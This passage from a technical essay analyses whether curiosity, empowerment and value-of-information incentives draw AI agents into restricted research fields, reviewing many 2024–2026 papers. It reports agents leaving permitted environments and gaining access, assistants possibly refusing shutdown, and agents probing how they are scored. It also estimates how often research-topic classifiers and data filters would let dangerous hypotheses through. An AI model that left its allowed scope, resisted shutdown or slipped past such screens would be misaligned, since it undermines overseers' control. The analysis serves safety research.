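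Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Typically, the agent faces a fork where one branch contains a copy of the other plus something more. Every goal the agent could best achieve in the smaller branch has a counterpart in the larger one, but not the other way round. The branch where the agent is shut down is usually very small.

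The theorem has two main limitations. It describes agents that follow the best possible policy for their goals, and Turner and colleagues leave the extension to learned policies to future work. It also counts reward functions, while designers don't choose theirs at random. A robot that earns reward only for making one permitted compound has no use for the forbidden technique unless the technique helps it make that compound. (Such agents may also want knowledge as a means to an end, with no curiosity reward at all.)

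Neither limitation helps much if the designers reward empowerment directly. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that power-seeking then follows directly from the agent's reward and is also a strategy for securing other rewards later. The robot chemist would seek the technique regardless of which compound it was asked to make.

### When a language model logs in

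*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures empowerment in agents that read and write text. It estimates how much an agent's actions, as it actually behaves, reveal about what it observes some random number of steps later. The researchers trained a neural network to pick out the real later observation from a set of decoys, with and without knowing the action. The more knowing the action helps the network, the more influence the action has. In two simple text games where the researchers could also calculate empowerment exactly, the estimates ranked situations similarly to the exact values (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

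Song and colleagues then gave agents 182 tasks on the administration site of a simulated online shop, where the agents first had to find a username and password on another page and log in. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of the 182 tasks. Entering valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, and entering invalid ones averaged −0.094. True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation. The agents received no reward for logging in. They suggest using jumps in estimated empowerment to detect agents that gain access to restricted areas, without having to list every possible way in.

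The experiment shows that the measure rises when an agent gains access, so training on it would presumably encourage agents to look for access. It doesn't show that these agents sought power, because the tasks required them to log in and their instructions told them which page had the credentials. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is power-seeking.

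In tasks on a copy of the website Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit, in 43 of 106 runs. It did poorly on the tasks, but its estimated empowerment was high because it reached many different pages. The model may have confused the copy with the original, but leaving the permitted area still raised its estimated empowerment, which makes this result more worrying for anyone who wants to use empowerment as a reward.

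### Empowering the user

Some researchers propose that an AI assistant should maximise the empowerment of the person it serves, so that it can be useful without guessing what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, maximising the person's empowerment also raises a lower bound on how well the person does on average across possible goals. The proof assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over all states, so a wish to cure a disease counts the same as a wish to spread one. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach to a coding assistant that suggests text for a programmer to accept or reject.

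An assistant that maximises only its user's channel capacity would generally provide a dangerous capability. If the user can bring about eight outcomes and the forbidden technique adds eight more, providing it raises the user's channel capacity from 3 bits to 4. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, note that such an assistant would offer as many options as possible, have no reason to ask for confirmation and ignore social norms. It would refuse only if it foresaw that the technique would leave the user with fewer options later.

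It might also fail to hand the technique over, but for a bad reason. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can help a person for three steps. It can clear the way to the person's four possible goals, which allows 13 different histories, or 3.7 bits. Or it can give the person a board of seven useless switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows $8^3 = 512$ histories, or 9 bits. The robot chooses the board because channel capacity doesn't depend on which options matter to anyone.

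A reward based on one user's channel capacity also ignores the effects on everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that empowered its user disempowered a bystander. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward overall.

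Heitzig and Potham replace channel capacity with the number of goals each person could attain, and combine these numbers in a way that gives the most weight to the people with the least power. They expect their assistant to give someone the means to harm themselves only if it believes they very probably won't, and to be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm others. They offer these expectations as hypotheses without formal analysis, but a small calculation with their formula shows how the reluctance would work.

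Suppose the user and one bystander can each attain eight goals. The forbidden technique would raise the user's total to 16, but with probability $q$ the user would misuse it and leave the bystander with only one attainable goal. With all three of the formula's aversion parameters (to inequality between people, inequality over time, and uncertainty) set to 1, and only one moment considered, the assistant tries to minimise the expected value of one divided by each person's number of goals, added up over people. It hands over the technique if

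$$\frac{1}{16} + (1-q)\,\frac{1}{8} + q < \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{8}$$

which means that $q$ must be below 1 in 14. An assistant that simply added up the two people's bits would accept a risk of up to 1 in 3. If misuse would affect a million bystanders in the same way, the limit under Heitzig and Potham's formula falls to 1 in 14 million.

An assistant of this kind would therefore withhold a capability that threatened many people, even from a user who was very unlikely to misuse it. But this depends on the assistant's estimate of $q$, and an assistant that can't tell a risk of 1 in a million from 1 in 100 million can't apply the limit reliably. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that either kind of measure is a safe objective by itself.

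An assistant that withholds a capability from the user might still have to enter the closed area itself, studying the technique to judge the risk. Heitzig and Potham also warn that an assistant could gain power inadvertently by doing research, because it may be the only one able to understand and use some of the findings it reports. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists other possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused or destroyed.

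## Curiosity signals in language models and AI research systems

Whether a curiosity signal can draw a language model towards a closed field depends on what its designers measure the novelty of. Unlike a robot, a language model in training often has no surroundings in which to find novelty. Yang and colleagues describe the model's state as the question plus the text it has written so far, with each action adding one token (a word or part of a word). The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the model encounters nothing new from outside itself.

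Designers of curiosity signals in 2025 and 2026 have measured novelty in the model's own answers, in evidence that helps answer a given question, and in experimental results. A signal based on surprising experimental results can give a model a strong reason to seek out a forbidden field, while one based on novel answers gives it almost none.

### Novelty in the model's own answers

Many language models learn to reason by practising on questions with known answers. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks each final result, and training makes the successful answers more likely. However, the model soon settles on a few ways of solving problems and stops trying others.

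Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), first tried a count bonus. They turned each answer into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, so that they could count visits to each cell. Most answers fell into the same few cells, so the counts hardly told them apart. They then used the improbability of the answer under the model itself:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

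Here $q$ is the question, $o_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gave each token. This is again surprisal, averaged over the answer, but it measures how unusual the model's own words are rather than how unexpected an event is.

A model that earned this bonus without limit could learn to write improbable nonsense. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward $r$:

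$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

The weight $\omega$ falls during training, $\alpha$ rescales the bonus, and $\kappa$ sets the cap. For example, if a correct answer receives 1, a wrong answer receives −1, $\omega$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 4, then the total reward for a correct answer is 1.10 if it was fairly predictable to the model ($B = 0.2$) and 1.25 if it was unusual ($B = 0.8$). The corresponding rewards for a wrong answer are −0.90 and −0.75. The reward is therefore highest for unusual correct answers and lowest for confident mistakes.

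With these settings, the cap also means that if the designers give −1 to any answer that contains forbidden material, the bonus can never raise its total above −0.75. But a capped bonus can still change which of two acceptable answers scores higher. If a predictable answer earns 1.10 and an unusual one has a task reward of 0.9, the unusual one ranks first with 1.125.

CDE's second bonus is for training methods that use a value estimate, which forecasts the reward a half-written answer will eventually earn. The researchers train several forecasters on different random samples of past answers and use the standard deviation of their forecasts as the bonus. The forecasts are similar for familiar kinds of answers and vary more for unfamiliar ones. Dai and colleagues prove that in a simplified mathematical setting this standard deviation estimates a pseudo-count bonus, and in their experiments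 it fell steadily during training.

They tested both bonuses on a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Average accuracy on four sets of competition-style maths problems rose from 48.2% to 50.6% with the bonus for improbable answers, and from 46.5% to 48.6% with the bonus for disagreement among 16 forecasters. These gains are modest, and the first depended on cutting the bonus during training. A model that kept the full bonus throughout scored 48.2%, the same as a model without one. The best schedule kept the bonus high early on and then reduced it sharply.

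Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, measure novelty by meaning. A small separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, $z$, and the program compares it with the lists for earlier answers to the same question, $\Phi(x)$:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,\Big(1 - \max_{z' \in \Phi(x)} \cos(z, z')\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 for two answers whose vectors point in the same direction and lower for less similar answers. A correct answer earns 1 minus its cosine with the most similar earlier answer, so a cosine of 0.9 earns 0.1. A wrong answer earns nothing, however original. On six maths benchmarks, this reward raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 4.0 percentage points. The full method, which also restarts hard problems from promising half-finished answers, raised it by 4.9 points, from 47.1% to 52.0%.

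Neither method gives a model a reason to look for a closed field, because the designers choose the questions and the model can't earn a novelty reward by moving on to a different one. In the four-coin example, the model earns more for finding a new way to solve a problem about coin A, but it never flips a coin.

Forbidden material could still enter through the method of an answer. Suppose a chemistry question has two correct solutions, one of which uses a forbidden technique, and all the earlier answers used the permitted one. Another permitted answer might have a similarity of 0.95 to the earlier ones and earn a reward of 0.05. The first answer to use the forbidden technique might have a similarity of 0.4 and earn 0.6, twelve times as much. Most of the extra reward would then disappear, because that answer joins the record for the question, but training would already have made the technique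 more likely.

Because ExTra requires answers to be correct, its novelty reward is limited to subjects where somebody has supplied an answer key. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVo, which doesn't need one. CoVo judges an answer by how consistently the intermediate steps lead to it, and adds a curiosity bonus for steps to which the model assigned a low probability. On one maths benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with CoVo reached 51.2%, against 51.8% for a version trained with the correct answers. Designers could therefore use CoVo to reward novelty in fields where nobody knows the answers, including forbidden ones, though they would still have to include those questions in the training set.

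### Information that helps to answer a set question

A model that can search for documents does have surroundings, because it doesn't know what a search will return. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, train such a model, called InfoReasoner, with a reward for useful searches. The calculation works in four steps:

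1. The model answers the question several times without the documents it found, and several times with them.
2. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one.
3. The program adds up the probability of each group, with the documents and without them.
4. The search earns the rise in the log probability of the correct group:

$$r_t = \log p(c^* \mid \text{with documents}) - \log p(c^* \mid \text{without documents})$$

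One example question is which city the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed in. The model has to identify the band as Buzzcocks and then find that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. If the documents raise the probability of "Bolton" from 0.1 to 0.8, the reward for the search is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1 nats. If they lower it to 0.05, the reward is about −0.7 nats.

The reward used by Hu and colleagues counts only evidence for one answer, which the designers already know, whereas the information gain of a knowledge-seeking agent counts any change in belief about anything. Hu and colleagues also considered rewarding a model for becoming more certain, whatever the answer, but rejected this for training because a model could earn the reward by becoming confidently wrong.

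On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 34.6% with the search reward at a weight of 0.6 and 29.9% without it. At weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 it averaged 32.7%, 31.5%, 30.4% and 32.0%. The model did better with the reward at every weight tested, but its scores rose and fell irregularly as the weight increased, so the experiment is better evidence for using the reward than for choosing 0.6.

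InfoReasoner gives no reward for reading about most forbidden fields. In the Buzzcocks example, a paper on bird-flu mutations doesn't change the probability of "Bolton", so reading it earns nothing. But forbidden material can earn a reward when it bears on a permitted question. If the best evidence about an approved vaccine question were in a restricted database, opening that database would earn the largest reward. A restricted document that is useless by itself could also earn a large reward when combined with another, since the two documents about Buzzcocks were worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

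### Surprise at findings

AutoDiscovery, a program that does research without a set question, uses the reward with the clearest route into a closed field. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) give it a dataset, a programming environment and a budget of 500 hypotheses. Language-model agents propose hypotheses, write code to test them on the data, and interpret the results. The program scores each one by how much the result changed a language model's estimate of whether the hypothesis is true.

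To measure belief, the program asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the "true" answers. The model doesn't answer the same way each time, so the count shows how sure it is. After the experiment, the program shows the model the result and asks $n$ more times. If $k$ answers were "true" before and $k'$ were "true" afterwards, the two beliefs are

$$\text{prior} = \text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k)$$

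$$\text{posterior} = \text{Beta}(1+k+k',\; 1+2n-k-k')$$

A Beta distribution is a curve over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1, and its average is the first of its two parameters divided by their sum. Bayesian surprise is the information gain, or divergence, from the prior to the posterior. The program counts a finding as a surprise only if the average belief also crosses 0.5.

Suppose the program queries the model ten times before the experiment and ten times after. If the model answers "true" nine times before and never after, its average belief falls from 0.83 to 0.45 and the divergence is about 4.1 nats, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise and scores 1. If it answers "true" nine times before and ten times after, its average belief stays above one half and the hypothesis scores 0.

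The scores guide a tree search. Each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one, and the program decides which branch to extend by this formula:

$$\text{UCT}(H) = \frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(H_{\text{parent}})}{N(H)}}$$

$N(H)$ is the number of hypotheses tested in the branch so far, and $C$ sets how much the search explores. The first part favours branches that have produced many surprises. The second part works like a count bonus, because it is large for branches the search has rarely tried.

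With $C = 1$ and a parent with 100 tests, a branch with 30 surprises in 60 tests scores 0.89, and a branch with no surprise in its only test scores 3.03, so the search extends the second branch next. If the designers blocked that branch but left it in the tree, its score would keep rising as the search tested hypotheses elsewhere, as happened when coin F was banned. The score would reach 3.72 once the parent had 1,000 tests.

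Across 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods given the same budget and the same model (OpenAI's GPT-4o). It did best on 17 of the 21.

These surprises are the model's own, so Agarwal and colleagues also asked people. For four datasets, they ran the search with Bayesian surprise and with three simpler rewards, in which the model just said whether it found a hypothesis surprising, interesting or useful. Three people with postgraduate training in science or engineering judged each of 1,620 hypotheses:

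| Reward that guided the search | Share of findings that surprised people | Human rating of interest | Human rating of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprised | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interested | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring how much a model's beliefs change therefore predicts what will surprise people fairly well, while asking the model what it finds surprising predicts it poorly. (The 67% can't be a simple average of the figures for judges with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject, which were 64%, 66% and 62%, because it is higher than all three.) The last two columns hardly vary, so the experiment gives no evidence that the surprising findings were more interesting or useful than the others, and nobody rated whether the findings were dangerous.

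AutoDiscovery works only with the data it receives and does no laboratory experiments, which limits what it can discover. But it could raise a forbidden question without anyone asking it to. If the virology laboratory gave it a table of flu strains with their mutations and the animals they infect, the program could propose that certain mutations help the virus spread between mammals. If the data contradicted the model's expectation, the program would propose more hypotheses of the same kind.

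### Sampling or curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that most language-model agents aren't curious at all. Schmidhuber is one of the researchers. They point out that a language model in use is a fixed function from text to the probabilities of the next token. Turning up the randomness, generating many answers or searching a tree of ideas changes how a program draws from that function, but doesn't improve the model's picture of the world. They call this stochastic exploration, and would keep the word "curiosity" for systems that meet certain commitments:

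| Commitment | What the system has to do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Forecast how the world will respond to its actions, not how its own text will look | Compare its forecasts with what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve those forecasts through what it observes during the task | Check that its errors fall more than those of a copy that didn't see the observations |
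| Act to learn | Choose actions partly by how much it expects them to improve the forecasts | Offer actions of similar task value, and see whether it prefers the informative one only while the curiosity signal is on |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the text in its working memory is gone | Clear the working memory and test the forecasts again |
| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions (needed only for open-ended curiosity) | None given |

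By this standard, CDE and CoVo fail the first commitment because their bonuses measure the model's own text. Systems that store notes on past failures and reuse them fail the third because they don't choose actions in order to learn. Research programs such as The AI Scientist and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve do impressive work, but they fail the fifth because people define the problems they work on.

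WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment behaves, revises them as it acts, and favors actions whose results the hypotheses predict badly. Amayuelas and colleagues count it as meeting the first four commitments. They say that AutoDiscovery comes closest to meeting the fifth, because it chooses its own questions, although people still supply the data.

They also consider three objections. One is that a language model does learn during a task, because its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its working memory. They accept that this could satisfy the first two commitments. But the model doesn't choose its actions for the sake of that improvement, and the improvement is lost once the text is gone. Designers could try to build a reward from such a model's predictions, but Elmoznino and colleagues proved that when actions change the agent's situation,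 no reward computed from a finite number of a frozen model's predictions can match information gain in every environment. Their best candidate reward also counts chance events whose effects last into the next step, though these teach the agent nothing about how the world works.

Another objection is that agents with tools already run commands and see the results. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interaction is necessary but not enough. They cite work by Leon Engländer and colleagues in which agents found useful information in their environment but failed to act on it.

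The remaining objection is that reinforcement learning does change the model itself. They answer that it usually does so between tasks, while a curious agent has to learn from what it has just seen and then act on it. This reply is weaker than the other two for anyone worried about closed fields, because a model could carry novelty-seeking habits from training into use without learning anything further.

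### Which commitments create the attraction

To head for a closed field because there is much to learn there, a system has to choose its actions by what it expects to learn (the third commitment on the list), and that learning has to be about something other than its own text (the first). A system that met only these two commitments would be drawn somewhat to the field, but the attraction would grow with obedience, as it did for coin F, only if the system also learned from its observations and retained what it learned.

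The fifth commitment determines how far a system can stray from its assigned questions. A system that can't choose its own questions enters a forbidden field only in the course of answering one it was given, whereas a system that sets its own questions could enter such a field unprompted.

A system that fails the list may still be drawn to a closed field. A count bonus doesn't meet the first commitment because it involves no forecast of the world, yet it drew the agent to coin F. The part of AutoDiscovery's search formula that favours neglected branches behaves the same way. Designers therefore shouldn't use Amayuelas and colleagues' definition of curiosity as a safety test.

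Their test for the third commitment could be adapted to measure the attraction directly. Researchers would offer a system two tasks of equal value, one of which touches a restricted topic, and compare its choices with the curiosity signal on and off. The experiments with CDE, ExTra, InfoReasoner and AutoDiscovery measured accuracy or the number of surprises on maths problems, general-knowledge questions and ordinary datasets, and didn't offer such a choice. The case that a novelty reward would draw a research system towards restricted work therefore rests on the formulas rather than on an observed preference.

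### Models kept ignorant of a field

Developers can keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject by leaving texts about it out of the training data (data filtering) or by training the finished model until it no longer gives the information (unlearning). Both methods should also make the model's predictions worst in that subject, so a reward for surprise should be highest there. This is an inference from the formulas, not a measured effect.

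In the nearest measurement, Dai and colleagues compared how much their value forecasters disagreed about the maths problems in the training set, about other maths problems, and about GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Disagreement was lower on the training set than on the other two, which supports the general idea that unfamiliar material earns a larger bonus. But nobody had filtered anything out of the model, and the forecasters estimated how likely an answer was to succeed, not how the world behaves.

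Suppose an experiment confirms a hazardous fact that specialists already know. Under AutoDiscovery's scoring rule, the result scores 0 for a model that has learned the fact, because the model answers "true" ten times out of ten both before and after. A model with no knowledge of the field might answer "true" five times out of ten beforehand, which puts its average belief at exactly one half, and the rule counts any change from there as a surprise. If it answers "true" six times out of ten afterwards, the result scores 1, the same as a result that overturned a firm belief, although the divergence is only 0.13 nats instead of 4.1.

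Agarwal and colleagues explain that their program expands the model's knowledge, which may lag behind human knowledge. A model trained on filtered data could therefore earn its reward in such a program by rediscovering what the filter removed.

Filtering a closed field out of a model's training data would probably make first contact with the field rarer and the reward for it larger, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger. A model has to think of a hypothesis before it can test it, and one that has read nothing about bird flu will rarely propose experiments on it and may not understand the results. But it doesn't need to propose many. If one hypothesis in 500 touches the closed field by chance, a search that tests 500 has a 63% chance of testing at least one that does, and a surprising result would send the search back to that branch.

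A system can also look for knowledge it lacks without a curiosity reward. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, built an agent that operates smartphone apps. Before each action, a language model predicts the next screen, and afterwards it describes the screen that actually appeared. The program measures the difference between the two descriptions (using Jensen-Shannon divergence plus an allowance for unlikely words) and adds up the results for each app. When the total passes a threshold, the program searches documentation, source code and records of earlier attempts, and writes a summary for the agent to use. This raised the success rate on 116 phone tasks by six percentage points on average, and to 88.8% with GPT-5.

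The same trigger, if applied to research topics, would tend to undo a training-data filter. If each step added 0.05 bits in a familiar field and 0.6 bits in the filtered field, the program would reach a threshold of 2 bits after 40 steps in the familiar field and after four in the filtered one. It would then fetch the documents that the developers had kept out of the training data, unless they were also missing from its search index.

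Designers could use a better-informed model to judge what counts as surprising. Known hazards would no longer count, because the model would already predict them. But the system would then contain the dangerous knowledge, and hazards nobody had discovered yet would still count as surprising.

### How research systems screen topics

Google's Co-Scientist, a group of language-model agents that generates hypotheses for scientists, screens users' research goals. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports a test of the classifiers that reject dangerous or unethical goals. The researchers used language models to help compile 1,200 adversarial goals on 40 biomedical and scientific topics, and just over 2,000 safe ones. The system passed all the checks. The researchers call the analysis preliminary and haven't published the goals, but offer them on request.

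If passing meant that no dangerous goal got through, the true failure rate on goals like these is probably below about 1 in 400. That is a good result for ordinary use. It is weaker evidence of protection against a determined person, who would reword a goal until it passed and could try kinds of request that the test didn't cover.

For a curious system, the larger gap is that the test covers goals, while a novelty reward takes effect after the system has accepted one. The same paper lists unsafe hypotheses arising from safe goals as a separate risk. A request to explain why some flu strains spread faster might pass any reasonable filter, yet the most surprising hypotheses might be the forbidden ones. If each hypothesis had a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a forbidden field, a search through 500 would have about a 39% chance of doing so at least once.

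The user of a program like AutoDiscovery supplies only data, so there is no research goal to screen. The program has a reviewing agent, but that agent checks whether an experiment followed its plan and can support a conclusion. To keep such a program out of a field, designers would have to screen the datasets or check every hypothesis before the program tests it. Checking each hypothesis would catch more, but it would require a much more accurate classifier. If the classifier missed 1 in 400 dangerous hypotheses, a run that proposed 500 of them would have about a 71% chance of getting at least one through.

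## Seeking knowledge without a curiosity reward

An agent that earns reward only for its task, with no curiosity reward, may still have a reason to enter a closed area. It benefits from knowing things that help it choose well, and some of those things may lie inside the area. This benefit, called the value of information, is how much better the agent expects to do at its task if it first learns something.

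The answer to the virology laboratory's forbidden question has no value to a mail-sorting robot, since it wouldn't change how the robot sorts the mail. If a curiosity reward makes the robot seek the answer, deleting the reward solves the problem. But an agent that has to choose a vaccine may seek the answer even without a curiosity reward, because the answer could change its choice.

### What a forbidden answer is worth

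Suppose the agent must choose between two vaccine designs. Design X gives a reward of 1 if a forbidden fact about the virus is true, which the agent thinks has a probability of one half, and 0 otherwise. Design Y gives 0.6 in either case. Without more information, the agent chooses Y and expects 0.6. If it can first test whether the fact is true, it expects to choose X and earn 1 half the time, and to choose Y and earn 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.8. It would therefore give up as much as 0.2 of task reward to run the test, even with no curiosity reward.

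In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker, meaning one that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Let $H_i$ be the possible facts, $u_{ij}$ the payoff of action $j$ if $H_i$ is true, and $E_k$ the possible results of the test. The proof goes as follows:

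1. Without the test, the agent takes the action that is best on its present probabilities, and expects

$$V_0 = \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

2. With the test, it takes the action that is best given each result, and expects

$$V_1 = \sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

3. The agent's present probabilities are the average of the probabilities it would have after each result, weighted by how likely the results are. The first line can therefore be rewritten as

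$$V_0 = \max_j \sum_k P(E_k) \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

4. $V_0$ is now the highest of several averages, one for each action, and $V_1$ is the average of the highest values. For any single result, the best action does at least as well as whichever action the agent would have taken without the test. So $V_1$ is at least as large as $V_0$.

Put simply, the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway.

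The two values are equal if the same action is best whatever the result, so information is worth something only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose the test of the forbidden fact is right 60% of the time. A positive result raises the probability of the fact to 0.6, which makes X no better than Y, so the test is worthless to the agent. A test that is right 80% of the time raises the expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.7, so it is worth 0.1.

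Information gain behaves differently, because it doesn't depend on the choice the agent faces. Here is the perfect test again, with different payoffs for the safe design:

| Payoff of design Y | Value of the test for the task | Information gain from the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 nats |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.69 nats |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.69 nats |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.69 nats |

A knowledge-seeking agent values the test equally in every row, but the vaccine agent values it less as design Y, the permitted alternative, gets better. Designers can therefore weaken the vaccine agent's incentive by improving design Y or by giving it a permitted test. After a permitted test that is right 80% of the time, the forbidden test is worth only another 0.1 on average. Higher stakes strengthen the incentive. If every payoff were a hundred times larger, the perfect test would be worth 20 instead of 0.2, with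 the same information gain.

Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct for the evidence they use. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the answer back further. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage included one in a 1954 book. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published two closely related arguments in 1931. In her example, a playing card lies face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13, but it may be 1/5 for someone who notices a mark on the back and knows which cards are marked. She showed that a person choosing between bets expects to gain at least as much with the extra detail as without it.

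### When it is better not to know

Good's theorem assumes that getting the information doesn't itself change the payoffs. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of a friend offering to tell you the end of the novel you are reading. Accepting costs no money but spoils the book, so they don't count the information as free.

Information can also hurt when other people react to it. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) notes that a player who moves second can lose by seeing the first player's move. Suppose two laboratories each choose a large or a small project. If both choose large, neither earns anything, and if both choose small, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the large project earns 3 and the small one earns 1. When neither can see the other's choice, in one equilibrium each chooses at random and earns 1.5 on average. If the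 first laboratory knows that the second will see its choice, it chooses large, and the second does best with a small project, which earns 1.

The second laboratory loses here because its rival knows it will look. If it could look in secret while its rival went on choosing at random, its expected payoff would be 2. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the usual comparison is between two different games. When he places both inside one larger game and improves only one player's information, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium.

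The other party may also have reacted in advance. In one case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would choose without any evidence and puts a dollar in it. Someone who has seen where the money is then offers you a note that you think is 90% likely to be right. You get the dollar if you ignore the note, but if you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings are only 90 cents.

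The remaining exception concerns agents that don't have exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele describe two urns of ten marbles each. A coin toss picks the urn, and a bet on the marble drawn from it wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If one urn is all black and the other all white, the bet is worth 1 to someone who doesn't know which urn the coin picked, and finding out first raises the expected payoff to 1.5. (This is only an average, since the answer may be the white urn, in which case the bet is worthless.)

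Now suppose the urns hold ten black and ten white marbles between them, but nobody knows how they are divided. Before learning which urn the coin picked, the agent can put the chance of black at exactly one half, and the bet is worth 1. If it learns that the urn is X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. An agent that always judges by the worst case would then refuse the bet and get 0, and it would do the same if the urn were Y. It would therefore pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn it is. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, roughly that an agent may take any option unless a single other option beats it on every probability the agent considers possible. This rule sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it to.

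These exceptions give little protection to a closed laboratory. Bird flu doesn't change its behaviour because an agent has learned about it, and a test that settles a question removes any vague probabilities about the answer. The exception for other people's reactions is the most useful to designers, because they can arrange for someone to react to what the agent knows, for example by taking it off the vaccine project. But an agent that expects to look without anyone noticing gains from looking, as the laboratory that looks in secret does.

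### A calculation in place of a drive

Good's theorem does not require the agent to enjoy learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an advanced AI could manage without any drive like human curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies their 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. They are replying to people who expect a superintelligence to value discovery because it would otherwise never learn anything. They argue that an AI can also investigate things because it has worked out that doing so is useful.

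Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine without a curiosity reward could still learn when to investigate things whose value it can't calculate in advance. The objection they answer is that a curious person might dig up an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and find treasure, while a calculating machine would walk past. They reply that the machine could study past cases in which idle investigation led to valuable discoveries and learn which kinds of oddity are worth a look. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging is easy. They also doubt that human curiosity is a good guide to what is worth knowing, since many students find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

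An AI without a curiosity drive wouldn't want to acquire one. People open car doors to get somewhere, such as the grocery store, and a drug that made opening the doors delightful wouldn't make them better at buying groceries. Yudkowsky and Soares call a purely practical calculation the "most likely" way for a superintelligence to do what curiosity does in humans, but they don't say it is guaranteed.

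The argument is convincing for a system that can do the calculation well. Weaker systems often can't, and a crude bonus for novelty may serve the robot chemist better than a poor estimate of value. Designers of weaker systems therefore have a practical reason to keep the curiosity reward, but that reason doesn't apply to a superintelligence.

The argument implies that removing the curiosity drive gets rid of only the agent's aimless interest in a closed area. Its remaining interest can still be broad. Suppose one in 50 unopened rooms has turned out to contain something worth 20 units of task reward. Opening the next one is then worth 0.4 units on average, even if the agent has no idea what is inside. A ban might raise this estimate, because people rarely lock up things that don't matter. If the agent thinks one in five locked rooms contains something as valuable, opening the closed room is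 worth 4 units. Almost any closed room will be useful for something if the agent's range of tasks is wide enough, just as keeping options open is useful for most goals.

An agent can also benefit from learning how its designers will score it, since this may change which action scores highest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in a real security incident seemed to be driven mainly by wanting to understand how they were scored.

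### When looking stops being worthwhile

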